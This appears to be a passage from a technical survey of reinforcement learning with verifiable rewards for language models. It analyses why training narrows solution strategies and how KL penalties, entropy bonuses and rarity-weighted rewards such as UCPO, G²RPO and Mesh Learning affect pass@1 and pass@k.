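### When the curves must cross

Training can make a model worse at some problems without making the pass@k curves cross. At very large k, a model solves almost everything except its hardest problems, so which model is ahead depends on those. Liu adds a condition, *fine coverage*, that only strategies with below-average fitness can solve the base model's hardest problems. The tilt reduces the share of every such strategy, which makes these problems even harder, so the base model must be ahead once k is large enough. If training leaves the problems in the same order of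 difficulty, the curves cross at most once.

This result conflicts with an assumption in Liu's appendix that every strategy has some chance of solving every problem. Under that assumption, fine coverage would require all strategies to be below average. The proof of the crossing doesn't use the assumption, so the result still holds without it if we exclude problems that no strategy can solve.

Fine coverage guarantees a crossing after any amount of training. Without it, whether the curves cross can depend on when training stops. For example, if the base model chooses between the same strategies A and B but uses A only 20% of the time, A's problems are the hardest for it. Training it to use A 60% of the time raises pass@1 from 44% to 52%. Success on B's problems falls from 80% to 40% per attempt, but the trained model is ahead at every k. If training continues until the model uses A 99% of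 the time, pass@1 reaches 59.8%, but the base model is ahead from k = 3 onwards. At k = 32, the base model solves nearly 100% of the problems and the trained model solves 71%.

Liu's claim that removing the crossing eliminates the entire gain in pass@1 is therefore too strong. The model trained to 60% A gained 8 points without a crossing. Under exclusive specialisation, the gain disappears only if we require that the model do no worse on any problem.

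The example also makes *ProRL* harder to explain than Liu suggests. Liu interprets the results of *ProRL* and of Yue and colleagues as two cases of one theorem, in which the curves cross only if the hard problems lack a good backup strategy. But under exclusive specialisation with a single fittest strategy, long enough training always produces a crossing, because every other strategy's share goes to zero. If a model stays ahead with longer training, either its strategies overlap or training does more than change their shares.

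The theorem does not cover the second possibility. In Liu's model, training only reweights strategies that the base model already has, and each strategy's success on each problem stays fixed. The conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen a model's range follows directly from these assumptions. Real training can make a strategy more reliable, as it did in the Countdown run, where better execution accounted for most of the improvement. It can also teach a model to match its method to the problem, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues found with forward and backward reasoning. In the example above, a model that learned to tell A's problems from B's would solve all of them on the first attempt.

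### When first-attempt accuracy collapses

In the runs that Yue and colleagues studied, the trained model kept its gain on the first attempt. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes a run that lost this gain too. Lin trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and an automatic grader that marked each program as right or wrong. Pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although the task and the grader stayed the same. Errors in the grader are an unlikely cause, because a model that had learned to exploit them would have kept its high score. The full curve comes from a single seed, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

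Selection among strategies with constant fitness cannot cause such a fall. Under the replicator equation, average fitness changes at the rate

dφ/dt = Σᵢ xᵢ (fᵢ − φ)²,

which is the variance of fitness and so is never negative. A model that collapses onto A in the example above ends with 60% accuracy, not zero. In Lin's run, something must have made the surviving solutions themselves worse.

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue that strategy collapse is still the underlying cause. They saw accuracy fall abruptly in models from the Qwen and Phi families under five training recipes, including GRPO with and without a KL penalty. On AIME 2026, GRPO raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13.3% to 43.3%, but every run with a standard recipe on that benchmark eventually collapsed.

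Their theory defines strategies by how training on one solution affects another. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of solution i's log-probability with respect to the network's parameters. A small update on solution j, with learning rate η and advantage Aⱼ, changes the log-probability of solution i by about

η Aⱼ (Uᵢ · Uⱼ).

If the product Uᵢ · Uⱼ is positive, rewarding j also makes i more likely. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if their product is positive and they respond almost identically to updates on every other solution in the sample. A further rule ensures that no solution belongs to more than one strategy.

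This definition identifies the groups that selection acts on, without anyone having to decide what counts as a method. It also roughly matches human categories. When Huang and colleagues had another language model sort correct MATH-500 solutions by method, pairs that used the same method had much more positive products than pairs that used different ones.

They then prove two theorems. The *concentration theorem* covers GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. If accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1, one strategy will very likely hold nearly all the probability for a given problem after an initial period. The proof adds up the effects of updates over all the solutions in a strategy to get a noisy replicator equation, then shows that a weighted sum of the strategies' shares tends to rise until one strategy dominates.

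The *minimum-capacity theorem* gives a lower limit on the number of usable strategies, proportional to

m N^(P − γ),

where N is the number of test problems, P is the accuracy and m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem had at the start. The last term, γ, limits how often a strategy for one problem produces another problem's correct answer. The reasoning is that a correct answer usually reveals which problem the model was solving, so an accurate model needs many distinguishable strategies. Huang and colleagues argue that concentration eventually pushes the number of strategies below this limit, at which point accuracy has to fall.

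The two theorems conflict less readily than this argument needs, because the second counts strategies for different problems separately. With 500 problems, four equally likely strategies for each at the start, an accuracy of 80% and γ = 0, the constant from the proof gives a minimum of about 185 strategies. A model that has collapsed onto one strategy per problem still has 500. It would fall below the minimum only if its accuracy were above 96%, and none of the models that Huang and colleagues trained with standard recipes scored that high on MATH-500.

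The proofs also differ on how fast training changes a model. With a learning rate of one in a million and solutions of 1,000 tokens, which fit the theorems' conditions, the concentration proof implies that a strategy can take over within a few updates. The capacity proof assumes that no solution's probability changes by more than about 0.1% over as many as 1,000 updates, which is far too little for a strategy to grow from 25% to 99%. Both are rough estimates that leave out constant factors, but they imply update sizes that differ by a factor of about a million. Any contradiction between the theorems could therefore come from these estimates, and would not show that accuracy has to fall.

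The concentration proof also does not cover equally good strategies. It assumes that two strategies have probability zero of having exactly equal average advantages, but with right-or-wrong rewards, two methods that always succeed necessarily have equal advantages. Drift or the ordinary gradient can still eliminate one of them, as the bandit and Countdown cases show.

The experiments give the idea better support than the proofs do. Huang and colleagues compute an index from the gradients vᵢ of the log-probabilities of a group's answers, this time taken with respect to the logits:

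‖Σᵢ vᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖².

The index is close to 1 if the gradients are unrelated and equals the number of answers if the gradients are identical. In the reported runs, it passed a warning threshold of 1.013 before accuracy collapsed. This is consistent with a loss of strategies, but the index would also rise if the model had started to repeat the same broken text.

A more specific test is to prompt the models to use particular methods. Huang and colleagues report that distinct strategies became increasingly inaccessible, whereas in the Countdown runs the late model could still complete many solutions once it was given the opening. Their strategy-balancing training method, Mesh Learning, also avoided the late fall (see "Paying more for rare correct solutions"). "Adding randomness or a tie to the starting model" discusses their theorem on why a fixed penalty may not be enough.

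On GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, strategies could concentrate without a collapse in accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the four shared answer options, which make γ close to 1 and the minimum-capacity limit nearly meaningless. This exception fits their theory, but it also confirms that a loss of strategies does not by itself ruin a model.

Lin's repeated experiments show that the fall does not depend on one unlucky seed or on REINFORCE alone. Lin trained models in chains of ten 20-step runs, with each run starting from the result of the previous one. With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by about 17 points from its peak to the end of a typical run under both REINFORCE and GRPO. GRPO still finished the chains with higher accuracy (20.7%, against 11.8% for REINFORCE) because more of the improvement carried over from one run to the next.

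Stopping each REINFORCE run soon after the step where the previous run had peaked, and continuing from the best checkpoint, raised the final figure to 22.2% over three seeds. This suggests that training past the peak causes much of the damage. The rule was less reliable with GRPO. Two of three seeds did better than GRPO without it, but the third collapsed in its last run and lowered the average to 17.0%.

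## Adding randomness or a tie to the starting model

A population under selection keeps its variety if mutation keeps producing the losing types, or if migrants bring them in from a place where they survive. In RLVR, developers can add randomness to the policy, which acts like mutation, or tie the policy to the starting model, which acts like migration. The tie is easier to analyse because the best policy under it has an exact formula.

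### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let strategy i have reward rᵢ, a share p₀ᵢ in the starting model and a share pᵢ in the trained policy. With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximises

Σ pᵢ rᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p₀ᵢ).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one strategy to another makes no difference, so rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/p₀ᵢ) has the same value for every strategy. Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ ∝ p₀ᵢ e^(rᵢ/β).

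This is the exponential tilt from the previous section with 1/β in place of training time, so the penalty in effect stops selection at a certain point. If two strategies start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one gets 73% of the probability at β = 0.1, as with Boltzmann exploration at that temperature, and over 99.99% at β = 0.01. In the format experiment, Zhao and colleagues used β values of 0.001 and 0.01. At 0.01, the worse strategy keeps at least a tenth of the probability only if its success rate is within 2.2 percentage points of the better one's.

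As in the analysis by Fan and colleagues, equally good strategies keep their starting ratio. If sampling luck moves two of them from 50–50 to 90–10, the penalty pulls them back, whereas the replicator equation would leave them there. But the starting ratio may already be lopsided. Suppose a model gives 10% to one correct strategy, 0.1% to another and the rest to wrong answers. Under a weak penalty, the optimum removes nearly all the wrong answers and puts 99% on the first strategy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that with weak penalties and equal rewards, the optimum itself tends to be concentrated, so better optimisation would not help.

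The formula also shows that the penalty, unlike mutation, cannot introduce a strategy that is absent from the starting model, whatever its reward. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty rules out collapse when the starting model gives every strategy some probability. This is true only in the sense that no strategy's share reaches zero. At β = 0.01, the losing strategy in the example above gets one attempt in 22,000.

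The learner may not find a good strategy that the starting model almost never uses, even when the optimum favors it. If the starting model uses a strategy once in a billion attempts, and that strategy succeeds 30 percentage points more often than its rival, the optimum at β = 0.01 uses it 99.99% of the time. But the learner would need about a billion attempts to see it once.

The strength of the penalty is hard to set. In the two-strategy example, β = 0.1 lowers reward by 0.027 per attempt, while β = 0.01 barely lowers it but preserves almost none of the weaker strategy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective, which the penalty opposes but doesn't change, so the balance needs careful tuning. If the reference model is periodically reset, as in *ProRL*, each stage tilts the shares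 further from where the last one ended. At β = 0.1, five stages that each reach their optimum take the better strategy from an even split to a 99.3% share, so a penalty with resets mostly slows selection down.

### Penalties that punish lost alternatives

The usual penalty is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages ln(p/p₀) over answers from the *trained* policy. Dropping a strategy adds little to this penalty. If the strategy had 10% of the starting probability and the others grow in proportion to fill the gap, the divergence is only 0.105. The *forward* KL divergence averages ln(p₀/p) over answers from the *starting* model, so it becomes infinite when any of that model's strategies disappears.

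Adding a forward penalty to natural-gradient training gives

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) + β (p₀ᵢ − pᵢ).

The last term represents immigration, because strategies arrive from the starting model at a constant rate, however rare they have become. When β is small, a strategy whose reward falls short by Δ settles at a share of about βp₀ᵢ/Δ, which has the same form as the selection-mutation balance μ/s. Under the reverse penalty, the inflow shrinks towards zero as the strategy becomes rare.

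Another alternative is the *Jensen–Shannon* (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. For two strategies with an even start, the exact optima are as follows.

| Penalty | Worse strategy's share (gap 0.1, β = 0.1) | Worse strategy's share (gap 0.1, β = 0.01) | Gap at which the winner reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 27% | 0.005% | 4.6β |
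| Forward KL | 29% | 4.8% | 49.5β |
| JS | 4.9% | less than one in a billion | 1.8β |

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested forward KL and JS penalties on mathematics and on writing database queries, calling the method DPH-RL. They compute the penalty from answers sampled from the initial policy, so the policy keeps training on solutions it has stopped producing. They report that the method improved both pass@1 and pass@k on the trained tasks and prevented forgetting on other tasks.

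Their result is better supported than their explanation. They argue that reverse KL speeds up the narrowing, but with no penalty the optimum puts all the probability on the best strategy, so a reverse KL penalty can only make that outcome less extreme. The table also shows that JS leaves less probability on the weaker strategy than reverse KL does at the same β. β values are not strictly comparable between divergences, but if JS helped, the rehearsal is a more likely reason than the shape of its optimum.

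*Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes GRPO's loss of variety to reverse KL and approximates forward KL instead. GX-Chen and colleagues found that naively using either direction of KL fails to preserve variety. This may be because, under both penalties, equally rewarded strategies keep their starting ratio, so a correct strategy that starts rare stays rare.

Huang and colleagues prove that any fixed KL or JS penalty has a limit. For every small ε, there is a finite number C such that the optimal policy puts at least 1 − ε of its probability on one strategy once that strategy's reward exceeds the second-best by C times β or more. The last column of the table gives this threshold for two strategies and ε = 1%. With reverse KL at β = 0.01, a lead of 4.6 percentage points is enough. The theorem describes the optimum for fixed rewards, so it doesn't cover exact ties or how long concentration takes.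 A stronger penalty can always raise the threshold above the lead, but it lowers the reward.

Neither the KL penalty nor the JS penalty prevented the late collapse on AIME 2026 described in the previous section, and neither changed scores consistently. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding a KL penalty to GRPO left the scores on AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 unchanged. A JS penalty raised the AIME 2025 score by 3.3 points and lowered the AIME 2026 score by the same amount. Each test has 30 problems and the model attempted each problem four times, so 3.3 points is a difference of four answers out of 120.

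### Keeping token entropy up

An *entropy bonus* adds β times the policy's entropy to the objective. It is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform distribution in place of the starting model. If developers could apply it to strategies, equally good strategies would end up equally common, but in language models they normally apply it to tokens.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, analyse why token entropy falls. The expected change in entropy at a given position in a text is roughly proportional to the average of −π × A × L over the possible next tokens. Here π is the token's probability, A is its advantage, and L is its log-probability minus the average log-probability at that position. Rewarding a likely token lowers entropy, and rewarding an unlikely one raises it. Pretrained models are often right where they are confident, so most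 rewards go to likely tokens and entropy falls. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested a closely related formula on successive checkpoints of 11 training runs, and it predicted the direction of the change in 42 of 44 cases.

According to Petrenko and colleagues, a plain bonus has two practical drawbacks. A fixed coefficient cannot adapt as entropy changes during training, and computing the exact bonus takes a lot of memory because it needs the score of every token in the vocabulary. They compare several alternatives.

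GRPO's standard limit keeps a token's probability within 20% of its value in the policy that generated the batch. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%. This matters mainly for rare tokens, since a token at 90% cannot rise by 20% anyway. If the limit held exactly, a token at 1% would need 22 batches to reach 50% under the standard rule and 16 under DAPO.

*ADAPO* adjusts the upper limit during training. The limit starts at 28% and moves between 20% and 32%, rising when entropy is below its initial level and falling when entropy is above it.

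*REPO* changes the advantage from A to A − βL. In the REPO-R version, β is ζ|A|. A controller doubles ζ when entropy drops below its initial level, halves it when entropy is too high, and can reverse its sign. At the largest setting, ζ = 0.05, a rare token with L = −4 gets 20% more credit in a correct answer, but REPO-R also reduces the penalty for that token in a wrong answer by 20%.

Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with software tools and unit tests check the result. They also trained the smaller model on competition mathematics. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their token entropy. Those trained with DAPO kept considerably more, but their entropy sometimes rose out of control. REPO-R and ADAPO both kept entropy steady and scored higher than GRPO and DAPO, respectively.

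The benefit was clearest when training continued on a new task. The researchers took the best checkpoint from one domain and trained it on the other, using three seeds. Models first trained with GRPO learned poorly in the second domain, while those first trained with DAPO, and especially REPO-R, could still explore.

The best AppWorld result, however, came from RLOO, a method without explicit entropy control. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others, and in these experiments it used each batch for only one update, so it always learned from fresh attempts. GRPO and the other variants went through each batch twice, which amplifies the loss of entropy.

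Part of the drop in entropy came from rounding. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, which biases the measured ratio between new and old probabilities upwards. Tokens whose probability is rising then hit the upper limit too early, and tokens whose probability is falling hit the lower limit too late, which is the opposite of what DAPO is designed to do. When Petrenko and colleagues removed the rounding and switched to a more precise number format, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose instead of collapsing. Software settings may therefore have caused part of the entropy collapse in earlier reports.

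### Does reward have to cost entropy?

In 2025, Cui and colleagues proposed an empirical law connecting reward and entropy. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, state it as

R = −a e^H + b,

where R is the reward on validation problems, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. On this curve, a model gains reward only by giving up entropy, and its reward cannot exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy.

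Liu derives the same curve from the exponential tilt in the special case where the starting model spreads its probability evenly over many strategies and fitness values just below the maximum are all about equally common. For other fitness distributions, e^(H/κ) replaces e^H, where the constant κ depends on the distribution. The law therefore follows from selection only under particular starting conditions.

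The even start is one such condition. If the better of two strategies starts with a 10% share, selection raises strategy entropy until the split is even, then lowers it. Entropy is 0.33 whether the better strategy has a 10% or a 90% share, but if the strategies succeed 60% and 50% of the time, the average reward is 0.51 at the 10% share and 0.59 at the 90% share. Liu proves that entropy rises at the start of training exactly when fitness and the logarithm of the starting share are negatively correlated, as they are here.

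Experiments have also found exceptions. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without entropy falling, and that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the task. According to *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025), early gains come with falling entropy in failed answers, while later gains depend on reinforcing uncertain tokens in otherwise predictable text.

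Yu and colleagues compared six RLVR methods at two model sizes and found no stable link between entropy and accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training but still reached 61% on MATH-500 with the smaller model and 71% with the larger one. Failed answers generally had higher token entropy than successful ones, even on the same questions, so a fall in overall entropy may only mean that the model fails less often.

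### Entropy over tokens and entropy over strategies

Even among correct answers, entropy mixes two things. Yu and colleagues separate them with an exact identity:

entropy of correct answers = entropy over strategies + average entropy within a strategy.

Suppose a model chooses evenly among 16 strategies and has 59 equally likely wordings for each. Its strategy entropy is ln 16 = 2.77 and its wording entropy is ln 59 = 4.08, a total of 6.85. Training then raises one strategy to 46.5%, splits the rest equally among the other 15, and increases the number of wordings for each strategy to 169. Strategy entropy falls to 2.14, but the total rises to 7.27. If all answers have the same length, average token entropy rises in proportion to the total, and a developer who monitors only average token entropy would conclude that variety had increased.

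The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a run in which token entropy collapsed while entropy over meanings stayed high. Most tokens carry out routine steps, and as the model becomes certain of these, average token entropy falls.

Image generators are an extreme case. The models that Tan and colleagues studied build a picture in steps, each of which adds random noise of a preset size. Training can change where a step leads but not how much noise it adds, so the policy's entropy is constant. The pictures still became more alike during training, and an entropy bonus could not have prevented this because training cannot change the entropy.

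To measure strategies directly, Yu and colleagues grouped correct, valid solutions by method and calculated an effective number of strategies, e raised to the strategy entropy. *Retention* is this number as a percentage of the base model's. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Method | MATH-500, single answer | MATH-500, pass@64 | Strategy retention |
|---|---|---|---|
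| Base model | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

KL-Cov restrains the token updates that reduce entropy most, and EP-GRPO adjusts advantages according to how uncertain the model is. Among the five trained models, those with higher retention always had higher pass@64, but single-answer accuracy did not follow the same ranking as either measure. DAPO was the most accurate. EP-GRPO beat plain GRPO on all three measures, so accuracy and variety do not trade off at a fixed rate.

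DAPO kept slightly fewer strategies than GRPO here and in the 3-billion-parameter model, where DAPO retained 91.1% and GRPO 94.2%. DAPO's wider upper limit can preserve token entropy, as Petrenko and colleagues found, without preserving more ways of solving a problem. But each result comes from one seed, and all the losses were modest compared with those in the Countdown runs.

### What undirected randomness costs

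An entropy bonus favours wrong answers as much as right ones, and there are far more wrong answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. For correct answers to outweigh these at the optimum, e^(1/β) must be about that large, which requires β to be below roughly 0.0009. At that β, a strategy whose success rate is one percentage point lower gets only about a hundred-thousandth of the better strategy's probability. A bonus strong enough to keep the slightly weaker strategy would therefore give nearly all the probability to nonsense. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but the bonus pushes towards it throughout.

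A KL penalty is better targeted because the starting model already gives nonsense almost no probability. The penalty also preserves that model's plausible mistakes, but these are easier to remove than a slightly weaker strategy. At β = 0.1, the probability of an always-wrong answer falls by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to that of an always-right one. For a strategy that succeeds 10 percentage points less often than another, the relative drop is only a factor of 2.7.

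Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, compared a plain entropy bonus with one that counts only correct answers. They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy, 1.5B | Pass@32, 1.5B | Average accuracy, 7B | Pass@32, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4% | 70.1% | 58.9% | 77.2% |
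| GRPO with a plain entropy bonus | 48.7% | 69.5% | 59.2% | 76.9% |
| GRPO with a correct-answers-only bonus | 50.6% | 71.6% | 61.1% | 78.5% |

The plain bonus raised token entropy but barely changed accuracy, and pass@32 fell slightly. The restricted bonus improved both. Its accuracy gain over GRPO was 1.9 to 2.4 points for all three seeds at each size.

Fu and colleagues also counted strategies on 441 MATH-500 problems. They used eight correct answers per problem from each 7-billion-parameter model so that the more accurate model had no advantage. The model trained with GRPO averaged 2.31 distinct strategies per problem, and the one trained with the restricted bonus averaged 2.68. The most common strategy's share was 68% with GRPO and 61% with the restricted bonus.

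Most of the restricted bonus is extra reward for being right. The bonus weights each correct answer by −(1 + ln π), where π is the probability of the whole text. If a common solution has a log-probability of −300 and a rarer one −310, their weights are 299 and 309, so the rarer solution gets only 3% more. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so the bonus can favour length as well as unusual methods.

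## Paying more for rare correct solutions

The entropy bonus for correct answers only rewards a rare solution slightly more than a common one. A designer can widen the gap by making a strategy's reward fall as its share rises, which is called negative frequency dependence. The simplest such rule divides the reward by the share.

### Dividing a reward by its share

Let strategy i have an average score rᵢ and a share xᵢ, and set its fitness to rᵢ/xᵢ. Two strategies then have equal fitness when their shares are proportional to their scores. Scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give shares of 0.6/1.1 and 0.5/1.1, or about 55% and 45%.

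The average fitness under this rule is always R, the sum of the scores, because each share cancels. The replicator equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = rᵢ − R xᵢ.

The mix is stable because each strategy's share returns to rᵢ/R from either side, and any deviation shrinks in proportion to e^(−Rt). If the better strategy in the example had an 80% share, its fitness would be 0.75 and its rival's would be 2.5, so its share would fall.

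The equation assumes that every strategy appears in every batch. A strategy that is missing from a batch receives no reward, so dividing by the share helps a rare strategy only once the learner has sampled it.

Equal fitness also lowers accuracy. The 55–45 mix scores 0.555 on average, compared with 0.6 for the better strategy alone. The loss grows with the number of weak strategies. If one strategy always succeeds and ten others each succeed 10% of the time, the best one gets half of the attempts and the average score is 0.55.

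David Goldberg and Jon Richardson introduced this idea to genetic algorithms in 1987 under the name *fitness sharing*. A genetic algorithm breeds a population of candidate solutions, which tends to crowd onto one peak of the scoring function. Goldberg and Richardson divided each candidate's score by a count of its neighbours, including itself. In the simplest version, a neighbour at distance d counts as 1 − d/σ if d is less than a chosen radius σ, and as zero otherwise. Ten identical candidates therefore each get a tenth of their score, and a peak twice as high as another attracts about twice as many candidates. The method requires a way to measure the distance between solutions, as well as a suitable radius. If the radius is too small, every candidate counts as unique and sharing has no effect, while too large a radius merges separate peaks.

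### Rarity as low probability

A language model assigns a probability to every text it writes, which gives a measure of rarity without any distance. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (UCPO), the method that Lochab and colleagues propose, uses this probability to move credit among the correct answers in a GRPO group. If n answers are correct and answer i has probability πᵢ, its fraction of the total credit is

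wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ (1/πᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/πⱼ).

The first part gives correct answers equal credit, as in GRPO, and the second gives more credit to unlikely ones. The total credit and the penalties for wrong answers stay the same. Lochab and colleagues prove that their objective has a single optimum, which spreads all the probability evenly over the correct answers.

UCPO's practical update is weaker than this theorem suggests. In the earlier example of a GRPO step, with five copies of answer A and two of answer B, the ratio of their probabilities rose from 2.5 to 2.9. UCPO at its default setting of τ = 0.2 still raises it to 2.8. For a learner with a separate score for each answer, UCPO slows the expected growth of the log-ratio by a fraction τ, so even τ = 1 only holds the ratio steady. This is because GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group, which cancels the part of the objective's gradient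 that would lower the probability of common answers.

The weights are much more extreme for whole texts. Two solutions with log-probabilities of −300 and −310 differ in probability by a factor of 22,000, so nearly all of the second part of the credit goes to the least likely correct text. In a group with six correct answers, that text would get twice its normal credit and the other five would get 80% of theirs. The favoured text may use a rare method, or it may just be the longest.

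Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. They compared UCPO with GRPO and five other methods, one of which adds an entropy-based bonus to the advantage:

| Model and training | AIME 2024, pass@64 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B, GRPO | 63.3% | 41.8% | 74.8% |
| with entropy-based advantage | 63.3% | 40.1% | 75.5% |
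| with UCPO | 66.7% | 39.7% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 7B, GRPO | 70.0% | 47.4% | 79.7% |
| with entropy-based advantage | 80.0% | 46.4% | 83.1% |
| with UCPO | 80.0% | 47.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 43.3% | 34.1% | 68.4% |
| with entropy-based advantage | 60.0% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| with UCPO | 56.7% | 33.9% | 73.2% |

UCPO's gains are in pass@64, while average pass@1 fell by 2 points in the smallest model and barely changed in the others. The 10-point gain on AIME 2024 reported in the abstract comes from the distilled 7-billion-parameter model and amounts to three problems out of 30. On the same test, UCPO improved Qwen2.5-7B by 13.3 points, but the entropy-based method improved it more and tied with UCPO on the distilled 7B model. UCPO's advantage over that method is clearer in average pass@64, where UCPO led for all three models.

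Too much pressure towards rare answers can lower performance. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered average pass@64 on four benchmarks from 84.5% to 80.9%, below GRPO's 81.9%. Lochab and colleagues suggest that the weights on unlikely answers become too large and noisy.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, measure rarity with the starting model's probability π₀ instead. A correct answer earns 1 − γ ln π₀, so the reward is larger for answers the starting model was unlikely to write. Wrong answers keep their original reward or get the opposite adjustment, which penalises unlikely mistakes more. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each correct answer a probability proportional to

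π₀^(1 − γ/β).

Unlike the plain KL penalty, this reward can even out the starting probabilities of correct answers. If one correct answer starts out 100 times as likely as another, setting γ to half of β reduces the ratio to 10 to 1, and setting γ equal to β makes the two equally likely. If γ is greater than β, the answer that started out rarer becomes the more common one.

Gai and colleagues tested the method on Countdown and mathematics with five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO, with gains of up to 6.7 points on AIME 2024. The conference summary of *Differential Smoothing* gives a maximum gain of 11.4% on one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks. Their experiments also suggest that how much variety helps depends on the task. A plain entropy bonus helped on Countdown, where problems have many solutions, but did worse than GRPO on MATH-500.

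### Rarity within a group of similar answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *G2RPO*, come closer to the original fitness sharing, because they count similar answers together. Their method, G²RPO, adds three steps to GRPO:

1. A small language model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar texts have similar numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the correct answers by their embeddings. Each of the K clusters counts as a strategy.
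3. Each correct answer gets a bonus of λ(1/(Ky) − 1), where y is its cluster's share of the correct answers.

Suppose eight of 16 attempts are correct, six in one cluster and two in another. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1, so the clusters get total credit of 6 and 2. With λ = 1.5, each answer in the larger cluster gets a bonus of −0.5 and each answer in the smaller one gets +1.5, so the totals become 3 and 5. This update can therefore reverse the narrowing, which UCPO's update cannot do for a learner with separate scores. If we ignore a further adjustment for wrong answers, the reversal happens when λ is larger than the advantage GRPO gives a correct answer. At λ = 1.5, that means problems with an accuracy above about 31%. On harder problems, the bonus only slows the narrowing.

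Accuracy improves more slowly when correct answers use a variety of methods. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, the probability of wrong answers falls at a rate proportional to Σy² + Σz², where the y values are the shares of different methods among the correct answers and the z values are the shares of different mistakes among the wrong ones. Suppose there are ten equally common mistakes. The sum is 1.1 if the correct answers all use one method, but 0.2 if they are spread evenly over ten, so accuracy improves less than a fifth as fast in the second case. G²RPO compensates by giving all wrong answers an extra penalty, which largely restored the original speed in training.

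The experiments used a DeepSeek-distilled model with 7 billion parameters and a Qwen3 base model with 14 billion, with plain GRPO as the only baseline:

| Result | 7B, GRPO | 7B, G²RPO | 14B, GRPO | 14B, G²RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 60.4% | 61.8% | 45.9% | 53.8% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 46.7% | 48.9% | 37.5% | 40.3% |
| Correct clusters per problem | 1.97 | 6.40 | 1.45 | 10.25 |

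These gains are in pass@1, and Rad and colleagues do not report pass@k on the two tests. The cluster counts are weak evidence of new methods, because they came from the same kind of clustering procedure that determined the model's bonus. Ten clusters in 16 attempts is also a lot for a mathematics problem, since Fu and colleagues found fewer than three distinct strategies among eight correct answers to MATH-500 problems. The problems and measures differ, but many of the clusters probably reflect differences in wording rather than method. The accuracy gains do not depend on how strategies are counted.

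### Prompting for several methods and balancing them

The bonuses described so far can only reward solutions that the model happens to sample. Mesh Learning, by Huang and colleagues, also prompts the model to try different methods. Before training, a larger language model writes four short prompts for each problem, each naming a different method but containing no calculations or answers. The model being trained then attempts the problem with each prompt.

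The second component keeps any one method from improving much faster than the others. For each of the four methods, it measures how much training has raised the average log-probability of the correct answers above that of the starting model. A softmax turns the four differences into proportions, and a penalty grows as these move away from 25% each. If the differences are 4, 3, 1 and 0, the proportions are 70%, 26%, 3% and 1%, so the penalty mainly pushes the first method down and the last two up. If all four differences rise by the same amount, the penalty does not change.

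Subtracting the starting model's value largely removes the bias towards longer answers, because it compares the old and new models on the same texts. Dividing by length instead would let the model raise a method's score by adding predictable filler.

This comparison makes Mesh Learning favour equal growth from the starting point, so a strategy that starts out ten times as likely as another can stay that way. It can measure a strategy's growth only if that strategy produces at least one correct answer, so the balancing term does not help a strategy that fails in every attempt.

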